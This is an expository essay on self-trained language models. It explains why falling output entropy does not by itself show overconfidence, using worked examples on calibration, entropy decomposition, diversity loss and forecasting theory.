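# Lower output entropy versus genuine miscalibration in self-trained language models

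## Self-training, entropy, confidence and calibration

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on text it generated. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Models often solve more problems after training on their own solutions, which cost less than human-written solutions to hard problems.

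Self-trained models also tend to become more certain. If someone asks such a model the same question twenty times, it gives fewer different answers than before, and the probabilities concentrate on one of them. Its output entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are, has fallen. Lower entropy doesn't by itself show that the model is better informed. The drop is justified if the model has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but entropy also falls if the model answers about as well as before and puts more probability on whatever it already favoured, including its mistakes.

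### One round of self-training

A round of self-training has up to three steps. First, the model generates answers to a set of questions. A rule then selects among the answers or assigns them rewards, though the simplest recipes skip this step. Finally, training raises the probability of the answers that were kept or rewarded, and the tuned model can start the next round. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran this loop without the second step on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions in at most 32 tokens each. They then fine-tuned it on all 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, without checking whether the answers were right, and repeated the process with the same questions for five rounds in all.

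Plain retraining of this sort can raise accuracy even though it adds no information about which answers are correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They removed empty responses and single-line stubs, then fine-tuned on the rest without running any of the code. Afterward, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, in a single attempt, up from 42.4%.

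A stricter method keeps only answers that prove correct, which requires an answer key or a test to run. *STaR* (2022) describes an early version in which a model solved problems step by step. Where it failed, it was given the correct answer and wrote a justification for it. The model was then fine-tuned on both its correct solutions and these justifications, and the process repeated. The filter checks only the final answer, so many poor explanations pass on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is often right. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on its own correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.62%. Training on the data set's original solutions instead lowered accuracy to 83.09%, which helps explain why developers use a model's own text, since it disturbs the model's existing habits less.

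To train a model without an answer key, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 responses to each question and treated the most frequent final answer as correct. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable, with a reward of 1 for every response that matched the majority and 0 for the others. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

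*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can be wrong. In a small sample, the most common answer may by chance differ from the model's most probable answer, and drawing more samples corrects this. Or the model's most probable answer may itself be false, in which case the samples generally cannot reveal the error without outside labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) places the majority vote in a larger family of rewards that a model supplies to itself. Some of these reward certainty directly, for example by rewarding low entropy. According to the paper's analysis, all of them push towards sharpening, which means concentrating the model's initial probabilities on fewer outputs.

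Self-distillation works differently. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate the probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model. In self-distillation one model plays both parts, and the teacher differs only in having extra information in front of it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher a question together with a worked demonstration and gave the student the question alone. The student writes an answer, both compute probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The extra material makes a large difference: on tasks that call for the right software command, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without a demonstration and 100% with one. Other versions replace the demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt; *Reinforcement Learning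 via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes this route and credits the basic idea to a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues. (The name has a looser use too. The Apple group applies it to plain retraining, where no teacher sees anything extra.)

Verified answers and a teacher's demonstrations carry information from outside the model. Plain retraining and majority rewards add no outside information about which answers are right, so any gain in accuracy must come from rearranging probabilities the model already had. But a model trained with outside information can still become more certain than it should be. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the teacher to a candidate in an open-book exam and the student to one in a closed-book exam. The student can learn the teacher's certainty without having the information that justified it.

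### Entropy, temperature and top-p

The measure of certainty in most of this work goes back to the American mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the field of information theory, in which the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p: zero for a certain outcome, large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

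H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, each answer has a surprise of 0.693, so the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the likely answer has a surprise of 0.105 and the unlikely one 2.303, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. If one answer has a probability of 100%, the entropy is zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so in the 90% and 10% case it is still 0.325 nats if the 10% answer is the correct one. We must also specify the outcomes when giving a language model's entropy, since single tokens, whole responses and final answers each have their own entropy.

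A language model's probabilities start out as logits, raw scores that can take any value, one per token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, written T, divides them first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and softens the distribution, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. For two options whose logits differ by 2.197, the probabilities are as follows.

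| Temperature | Favoured option | Other option | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.066 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.562 |

The favoured option is the same in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) relies on this property, which means temperature can correct a classifier's confidence without changing its accuracy.

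Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. With p = 0.95, the sampler keeps the first three, which add up to 97%, and discards the fourth. If one token has a probability of 95% or more, the sampler always picks it.

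Temperature and top-p affect self-training both when the model generates its training answers and when someone tests the result. Answers sampled with top-p vary less than answers sampled from the model's full distribution, so a model trained on them learns to copy a sharper version of itself. If a tester lowers the temperature between two measurements, the entropy of the sampled answers will fall even if training has changed nothing.

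### Four ways to read confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. Researchers read it in at least four ways.

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters as the next token. Models often favour a particular letter whatever the question, so Sumit and colleagues subtracted each letter's average score across the test before converting the scores back into probabilities.

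A free-form answer has no multiple-choice letter to score, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product penalizes long answers for their length. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines as exp((1/m) Σ ln ℓᵢ) for an answer of m tokens with probabilities ℓᵢ. An answer of two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. Neither figure is strictly the chance that the answer is true, because the model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

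Agreement among samples measures confidence by having the model answer the same question n times and taking the share of the most frequent answer. If seven answers out of ten match, the confidence is 70%. This avoids the problem of wording, as long as equivalent answers are counted as the same.

The last and simplest reading is the percentage the model writes when the prompt asks for one. That figure is generated text, so it need not track the model's underlying probabilities. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the word "True" as the confidence score.

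These readings can differ widely, and even a single reading can vary for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token probabilities. The geometric mean of those probabilities averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The bare question made the models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the original prompt made them look overconfident in all 20. The ranking of answers changed as well as the overall level, with probabilities computed after the original prompt placing right answers above wrong ones far more reliably.

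No single method of measuring confidence is best everywhere. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, with 50 questions per benchmark. On GPQA, agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to skip. Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods reliably. On the AIME problems, the model gave a usable percentage in only 3 of 50 cases. Those percentages averaged 92%, although nearly all the model's majority answers on AIME were wrong. A claim that a model became more confident is therefore incomplete without the measure used, and a comparison before and after training means little unless the method and the prompt stayed the same.

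### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and the survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster had put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. No single forecast could have shown this. For a model that answers questions, Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

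P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. This definition covers only the answer the model chose, while stricter versions also test the probabilities it assigned to the other options.

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is by grouping its answers into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare an old 5-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The modern network made fewer mistakes but was less well calibrated. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy,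 while the old network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into a number. For n answers in bins B₁ to B_M it is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the accuracy in a bin and conf its mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It holds 60 answers at a mean confidence of 0.90 and gets 48 of them right, an accuracy of 0.80. It holds the other 40 at 0.60 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The bins are off by 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The measure has defects, among them some sensitivity to the choice of bins.

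ECE also has no sign, so it would still be 0.08 if every error ran in the opposite direction. To show direction, Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce use the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the gap is +0.04. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident bin offsets part of the overconfident one. When nearly all the error runs in one direction, the gap and the ECE have nearly the same magnitude. In the Salesforce group's tests of the model Qwen3-8B on science questions, before any self-distillation, its stated confidence averaged 89.7% and its accuracy was 31.0%. Its gap and its ECE were both 0.587.

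People and software act on a model's confidence scores. Silva Filho and colleagues work out that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to raise the alarm only above 80%, but the rule is only as good as the model's calibration. Suppose a company sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human checker, and self-training then raises the model's confidence in all its answers without changing its accuracy. Mistakes that used to get 70% confidence now get 85% and go out unchecked. An accuracy benchmark would not reveal this change, because the model still gets as many answers right as before.

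## What kinds of uncertainty disappear when entropy falls

Papers on self-training use "entropy" for the unpredictability of next tokens, whole responses, or final answers. Training can lower one of these without changing another, so if a paper reports only that entropy fell, we can't tell which of them became more predictable.

### Tokens, responses and answers

Training software usually logs the average next-token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, averaged over all positions and responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this policy entropy, because "policy" is their word for the model being trained. It can fall very quickly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses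 to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Policy entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and then settled near zero.

Response entropy treats each complete response as one outcome. It equals the sum of the next-token entropies along a response, averaged over responses, so longer responses tend to contribute more. If a model learns to write shorter responses, its response entropy can fall even if its average entropy per token stays the same.

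Final-answer entropy is the entropy over distinct answers, where each answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that give it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a version for free-form text called semantic entropy.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France before and after a round of training that favours short replies. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count each word as one token, plus one token to end the reply.

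| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 80% |
| "It's Paris" | 30% | 5% |
| "The capital is Paris" | 20% | 5% |
| "London" | 10% | 10% |
| Average next-token entropy (nats) | 0.499 | 0.338 |
| Response entropy (nats) | 1.280 | 0.708 |
| Final-answer entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The average next-token entropy has fallen by about a third and the response entropy by nearly half, but the model has become less uncertain only about phrasing. It still answers Paris nine times in ten and London once in ten, so the final-answer entropy hasn't changed.

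Grouping answers by meaning is easy when they are numbers or option letters. For sentences, Kuhn and colleagues gave a smaller model the question and a pair of answers, and grouped the two answers together if the model classified each as implying the other. This method agreed with hand labels 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on a set of conversational questions.

The grouping can also go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the year 1998 and others the exact date, 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so found uncertainty where there was probably none. Grouping still makes wrong answers easier to detect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy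 scored 0.790 at this and entropy without grouping scored 0.691, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) also uses such groups to measure confidence, taking the share of sampled answers in the largest group.

### Splitting response entropy by success

Response entropy could fall because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it gives fewer good alternatives. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, derive a formula that separates the two. It applies to reward training in which a program called a verifier marks each response right or wrong by its final answer. Let Y be the response, R the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and p the probability that a response is right.

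The derivation uses the chain rule for entropy: the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty remains about the other once we know the first. We can apply the rule in either order:

H(Y, R) = H(Y) + H(R | Y)

H(Y, R) = H(R) + H(Y | R)

The vertical bar means "once we know". The verifier always gives the same response the same mark, so knowing the response leaves no doubt about the mark, and H(R | Y) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives H(Y) = H(R) + H(Y | R). The last piece is an average over right and wrong responses, weighted by how often each occurs:

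H(Y) = H(R) + p × H(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p) × H(Y | R = 0)

Response entropy therefore exactly equals the uncertainty about success, plus the weighted variety among correct responses, plus the weighted variety among failed ones.

The uncertainty about success, H(R), is a two-outcome entropy, so it is zero when either success or failure is certain. A drop in H(R) therefore doesn't by itself show that the model succeeds more often.

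The variety among correct responses has two sources. A student might solve a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, and could write up either solution in many ways. If Z is the strategy, the chain rule gives

H(Y | R = 1) = H(Z | R = 1) + H(Y | Z, R = 1)

which is the variety of strategies plus the variety of wordings within a strategy. (Yu and colleagues first set aside responses that reach the right answer by invalid steps, and their full formula has extra terms for these.)

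We can learn little from the total entropy about which kinds of uncertainty have disappeared. Suppose a model has 32 equally likely responses to a problem. Sixteen are wrong, and the other sixteen are right, made up of four strategies with four wordings each. The response entropy is ln 32, or 3.466 nats. Three changes can each lower it by ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

| Entropy in nats | Start | Errors removed | Strategies lost | Wordings lost |
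|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about success | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Strategies (weighted) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Wordings (weighted) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Failed responses (weighted) | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Total | 3.466 | 2.773 | 2.773 | 2.773 |
| Success rate | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When the errors disappear, the model keeps all sixteen correct responses and its success rate doubles. When variation in strategy disappears, the model still succeeds half the time, but always by the same method. When variation in wording disappears, it keeps all four methods but writes each in only one way, which is hardly a loss. Total entropy falls by the same amount in each case, so the total alone can't show which kind of uncertainty disappeared.

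### Six reward-training methods compared

Yu and colleagues then looked at what actual training removes. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with six reward-training methods, including GRPO. Each run went once through the same 8,000 problems, with eight sampled responses per problem and a reward only for a correct final answer. They measured the accuracy of a single response generated by taking the most probable token at every step, and pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 sampled attempts.

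They sorted correct responses by strategy, checked the sorting against human judgements, and computed the effective number of strategies, exp(H(Z)). Four equally common strategies count as 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the correct responses and the others for 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.2. Strategy retention is this number after training divided by the number before. The table gives results for four of the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

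| Model and method | Accuracy | pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| 3B, EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, untrained | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
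| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Methods with lower entropy were not consistently more or less accurate. In the clearest case, GTPO's average next-token entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the method finished at 61.0% and 71.0%, far above the untrained models. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five benchmarks, 27.75%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.35%. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average. These averages are imprecise because two of the five benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, where one more solved problem raises the exam score by 3.3 points.

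Failed responses had a higher average next-token entropy than correct ones at all 12 endpoints. Harder questions could explain this difference, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within individual questions, using 40 to 57 per model that had produced plenty of both kinds of response. Failed responses again had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the confidence interval excluded equality in all but the two GTPO models. A model's average entropy can therefore fall just because more of its responses are correct. For example, if the average is 0.2 in correct responses and 0.4 in failed ones, improving from 50% to 80% correct lowers the overall average from 0.30 to 0.24, even if nothing changes within either group.

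Every method also lost some variety of strategy. At 3B, retention was lowest for GTPO, at 83.7%, and highest for EP-GRPO, at 99.9%. The same two methods were lowest and highest at 7B, at 85.9% and 96.2%. Methods that retained more tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. The 7B run of Clip-Cov has no pass@64 score because, late in training, its responses grew to the length limit and stopped containing a final answer. These correlations are based on very few points, and GTPO is well below the rest at both sizes. Without it, the remaining 3B methods differ by only 2.4 points in pass@64. At 3B, most of the trained models scored slightly higher than the untrained one on pass@64 despite losing some strategies.

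The study is also limited because each method had a single run with one random seed, all the models came from one family, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. The experiment didn't measure how much the wording varied within a strategy, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in entropy was harmless. It does establish fairly well that a model can lose nearly all its next-token entropy and still answer far better than before.

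### What repeated sampling loses

Many systems sample several responses and keep the best one, for instance when a program can test each candidate. They depend on the samples being different. As Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and this depends only on p. In the example of the 32 responses, the model that lost three of its four strategies still has p = 50%, so its pass@k on that problem is unchanged.

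Losing strategies hurts repeated sampling if a model that could sometimes solve every problem becomes one that always solves some and never solves the rest. Suppose two models each solve 50% of problems on average with one attempt. The first has an even chance on every problem, so with eight attempts it solves 99.6% of them. The second has a single method that always works on half the problems and never works on the rest, so it solves 50% however many times it tries.

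Self-distillation seems to push models in that direction. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared it with GRPO on four sets of science questions. The self-distillation teacher saw one of the student's own correct responses as a demonstration. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods averaged about the same on a single attempt (72.7% for self-distillation and 71.9% for GRPO), but with 16 attempts self-distillation reached 78.7% and GRPO 83.6%.

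They trace this to the demonstration. It is more likely to use a common method than a rare one, and a teacher model given a solution assigns more probability to responses that resemble it. Suppose one correct response starts out three times as probable as another. The ideal solution for reward training with a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the ratio at three, since both responses earn the same reward. The ideal solution for self-distillation raises the ratio whenever the demonstrations favour the response that was already more common.

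Real reward training doesn't reach that ideal. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions and a program that identifies which one a response gives. They measured variety as the chance that two correct responses give different solutions. Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch would favor more accurate models, because they produce more correct responses to count. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sum "effective entropy" over correct responses only, and they acknowledge that this measure also mixes variety with success rate.

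D'Aliberti and colleagues found that reward training reduced variety, by their measure, in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way; after one form of training, it did so on as few as 22. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more frequent still. Their remedy stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains the model on all of them equally. It raised both accuracy and variety, which suggests that improving accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety.

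Given enough attempts, a starting model can outperform its trained version. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), GRPO training raised single-attempt accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, but the trained model fell below the starting model when both had many attempts per problem (high k). Rath and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yue and colleagues that found the same crossover at tens to hundreds of attempts. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the starting model's entropy narrowed the gap but did not close it, so a change of temperature does not fully explain the loss.

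Higher entropy does not guarantee useful variety either. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher average next-token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from extra attempts. Rath and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own shortest correct solutions to school-level word problems. Entropy over final answers rose by 0.09 nats, while single-attempt accuracy fell by one or two points. GRPO lowered the same entropy by 0.16 nats and raised accuracy by about five points. At 8 and 32 attempts, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports that some methods designed to promote variety raised entropy substantially without improving reasoning.

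### Monotonous models and overconfident models

Lost variety is a real problem, but it is a different fault from overconfidence. The terminology can hide this difference. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic miscalibration" for confidence that doesn't match correctness and "distributional miscalibration" for outputs that cover too little of the range of valid responses. Detecting overconfidence requires knowing how often the model is right, while detecting lost variety requires a reference for how varied its responses ought to be. A model can meet either standard while failing the other.

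OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was close to calibrated on one task, even though it usually repeated the same answer to each problem. D'Aliberti and colleagues gave it 128 graph-colouring problems, which require colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Each problem had several valid solutions. The model answered each problem eight times, and all 1,024 answers were valid, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. Measured by agreement among samples, the model's confidence averaged at least 95%, and its answers were always right, so it was not overconfident.

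When a question has several right answers, agreement among samples partly measures variety, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean doubt. A model that spread its answers evenly over six valid colourings would have about 17% agreement and 100% accuracy. Reading agreement as confidence could therefore make a more varied model look worse.

The opposite case is a model that varies its wording but is too sure of its answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies self-consistent errors, where 15 sampled responses all have the same wrong meaning, whatever their phrasing. Suppose a model phrases its responses in many ways but never changes its answer to a question, and is right on 70 questions out of 100. Its response entropy is high, but its confidence by agreement is 100% and its accuracy is 70%, so its overconfidence gap is +0.30. Semantic entropy can't flag these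 errors, because all the samples fall into one group. In the paper's tests on four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at distinguishing self-consistent errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, but above 0.8 for errors that varied between samples.

Training can also make a model's explanations less varied while its calibration either improves or worsens. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. It measured how varied the models' explanations were and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's explanations became less varied, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 35.3 to 22.8 percentage points. On a broad test of academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations also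 became less varied, but this error rose from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

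## Why lower entropy alone does not show overconfidence

Someone who watches a model's entropy fall during self-training could easily conclude that the model is becoming overconfident. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model was calibrated before training.
2. Its entropy fell.
3. So its confidence in its answers rose.
4. Its accuracy did not rise as much.

If all four claims are true, the model is now overconfident, because it started with no overconfidence gap and its confidence rose more than its accuracy. But measuring entropy shows only that entropy fell. The claims about the starting point, confidence and accuracy need separate evidence, and each can be false.

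### Where the argument can fail

The starting model may not be calibrated. Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 75%. If training raises its confidence to 75% and leaves its accuracy unchanged, its entropy will usually fall while its calibration improves. Other models start out overconfident. The model that Sumit and colleagues retrained on its own answers had a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3% before the retraining. It would be correct to call such a model overconfident after training, but not because its entropy fell.

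Confidence doesn't have to rise when entropy falls. Often the model has only settled on one way of phrasing its answers, as in the example of the capital of France. But entropy over the final answers can also fall without confidence rising. Suppose a model gives the five options of a question probabilities of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. After training, it gives the first two options 55% and 45% and the other three 0%. The final-answer entropy has dropped from 1.228 to 0.688 nats because the model has ruled out three options, but its confidence in its chosen answer has fallen by five percentage points.

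With only two options, lower entropy on a single question means higher confidence, but lower average entropy over many questions need not mean higher average confidence. Suppose a model gives 75% to its chosen answer on every question, for an entropy of 0.562 nats each. After training, it gives 100% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest. The average entropy falls to 0.347 nats, but the mean confidence is still 75%. If the model gets all of the 100% questions and half of the 50% questions right, it is perfectly calibrated, and a user can now see which answers to check.

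Accuracy may rise as much as confidence, or more. The GTPO models in the comparison by Yu and colleagues lost nearly all their next-token entropy and gained 12 and 35 percentage points of accuracy. No entropy measurement can show whether a model's accuracy rose.

### One set of predictions, two answer keys

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities. Calibration depends on those probabilities and on which answers are correct.

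Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gives each chosen answer a probability of 90%. We then mark the same predictions against two different answer keys. The model's answers match key A on 90 questions and key B on 70.

| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per question (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | +0.20 |
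| Log loss (nats) | 0.325 | 0.765 |

The model is perfectly calibrated under key A and badly overconfident under key B, but its entropy is the same under both. Any rule that classifies a model as overconfident when its entropy is below some threshold gives the same result for both keys, so it is wrong for one of them. The same is true of any other number computed from the probabilities alone, such as the response entropy or the share of samples that agree.

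A drop in entropy doesn't show overconfidence either. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions, giving 70% probability to its chosen answer each time, and gets 70 right, so it is calibrated. After training, it gives 90% each time. It is still calibrated if it corrected 20 of its mistakes, but overconfident if it kept all its original answers. In both cases, its entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.325 nats per question.

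If most self-trained models with a similar fall in entropy had turned out to be overconfident, we would have some reason to suspect the next one. But we would know this only from measuring the earlier models' accuracy, and the pattern might not carry over to a different model or training method. It may not hold even within one experiment. Sumit and colleagues found that nearly equal falls in entropy could accompany a rise, a fall or no change in the overconfidence gap, and that confidence could shift while entropy stayed flat.

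### Sharpness and calibration

In their work on statistical forecasting, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish sharpness from calibration in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecaster's probability distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the events that follow. Their advice to forecasters is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

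They illustrate the distinction with imaginary forecasters, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) adds several more. We can think of them as forecasting tomorrow's temperature, measured as a difference from the seasonal average. The temperature is the sum of two random parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One is the state of the atmosphere, which an expert can observe today, and the other is chance, which nobody can foresee. Each forecast is a bell curve.

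- The informed forecaster observes the state and centres a curve of variance 1 on it.
- The unconditional forecaster ignores the state and issues the same curve every day, centred on 0 with variance 2.
- The sign-reversed forecaster observes the state but gets its sign wrong, so a warm signal produces a cold forecast. The curve has variance 1.
- The noisily informed forecaster reads the state with some error (of variance 0.5 here), takes the reading at face value and also issues a curve of variance 1.
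- The recalibrated forecaster has the same noisy reading but allows for the error, by moving the centre a third of the way back to 0 and widening the curve to a variance of 1.33.

Pohle's formulas give these values:

| Forecaster | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Recalibrated | 1.563 | 1.563 |
| Unconditional | 1.766 | 1.766 |
| Noisily informed | 1.419 | 1.669 |
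| Sign-reversed | 1.419 | 3.419 |

Three forecasters have the same entropy, but one is the best in the table and another is by far the worst. We could not tell them apart by the width of their curves alone.

Of any two of the three calibrated forecasters (informed, recalibrated and unconditional), the sharper one has the lower log loss. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that this holds generally and deliberately left open which kind of calibration it requires. Pohle credits Tsyplakov with a 2011 proof that it holds if the forecasts are autocalibrated. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across all the occasions on which it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The expected log loss of such a forecaster equals the expected entropy of its forecasts, so lowering one lowers the other.

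Perfect autocalibration is rare in practice, because real forecasters work with noisy information and imperfect models. Without it, a sharper forecast can be worse. The recalibrated forecaster has the same reading of the atmosphere as the noisily informed one, but it has a lower log loss because its forecasts are less sharp.

Pohle therefore replaces sharpness with resolution, which measures how much the forecasts help to distinguish one outcome from another. For any forecaster,

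expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

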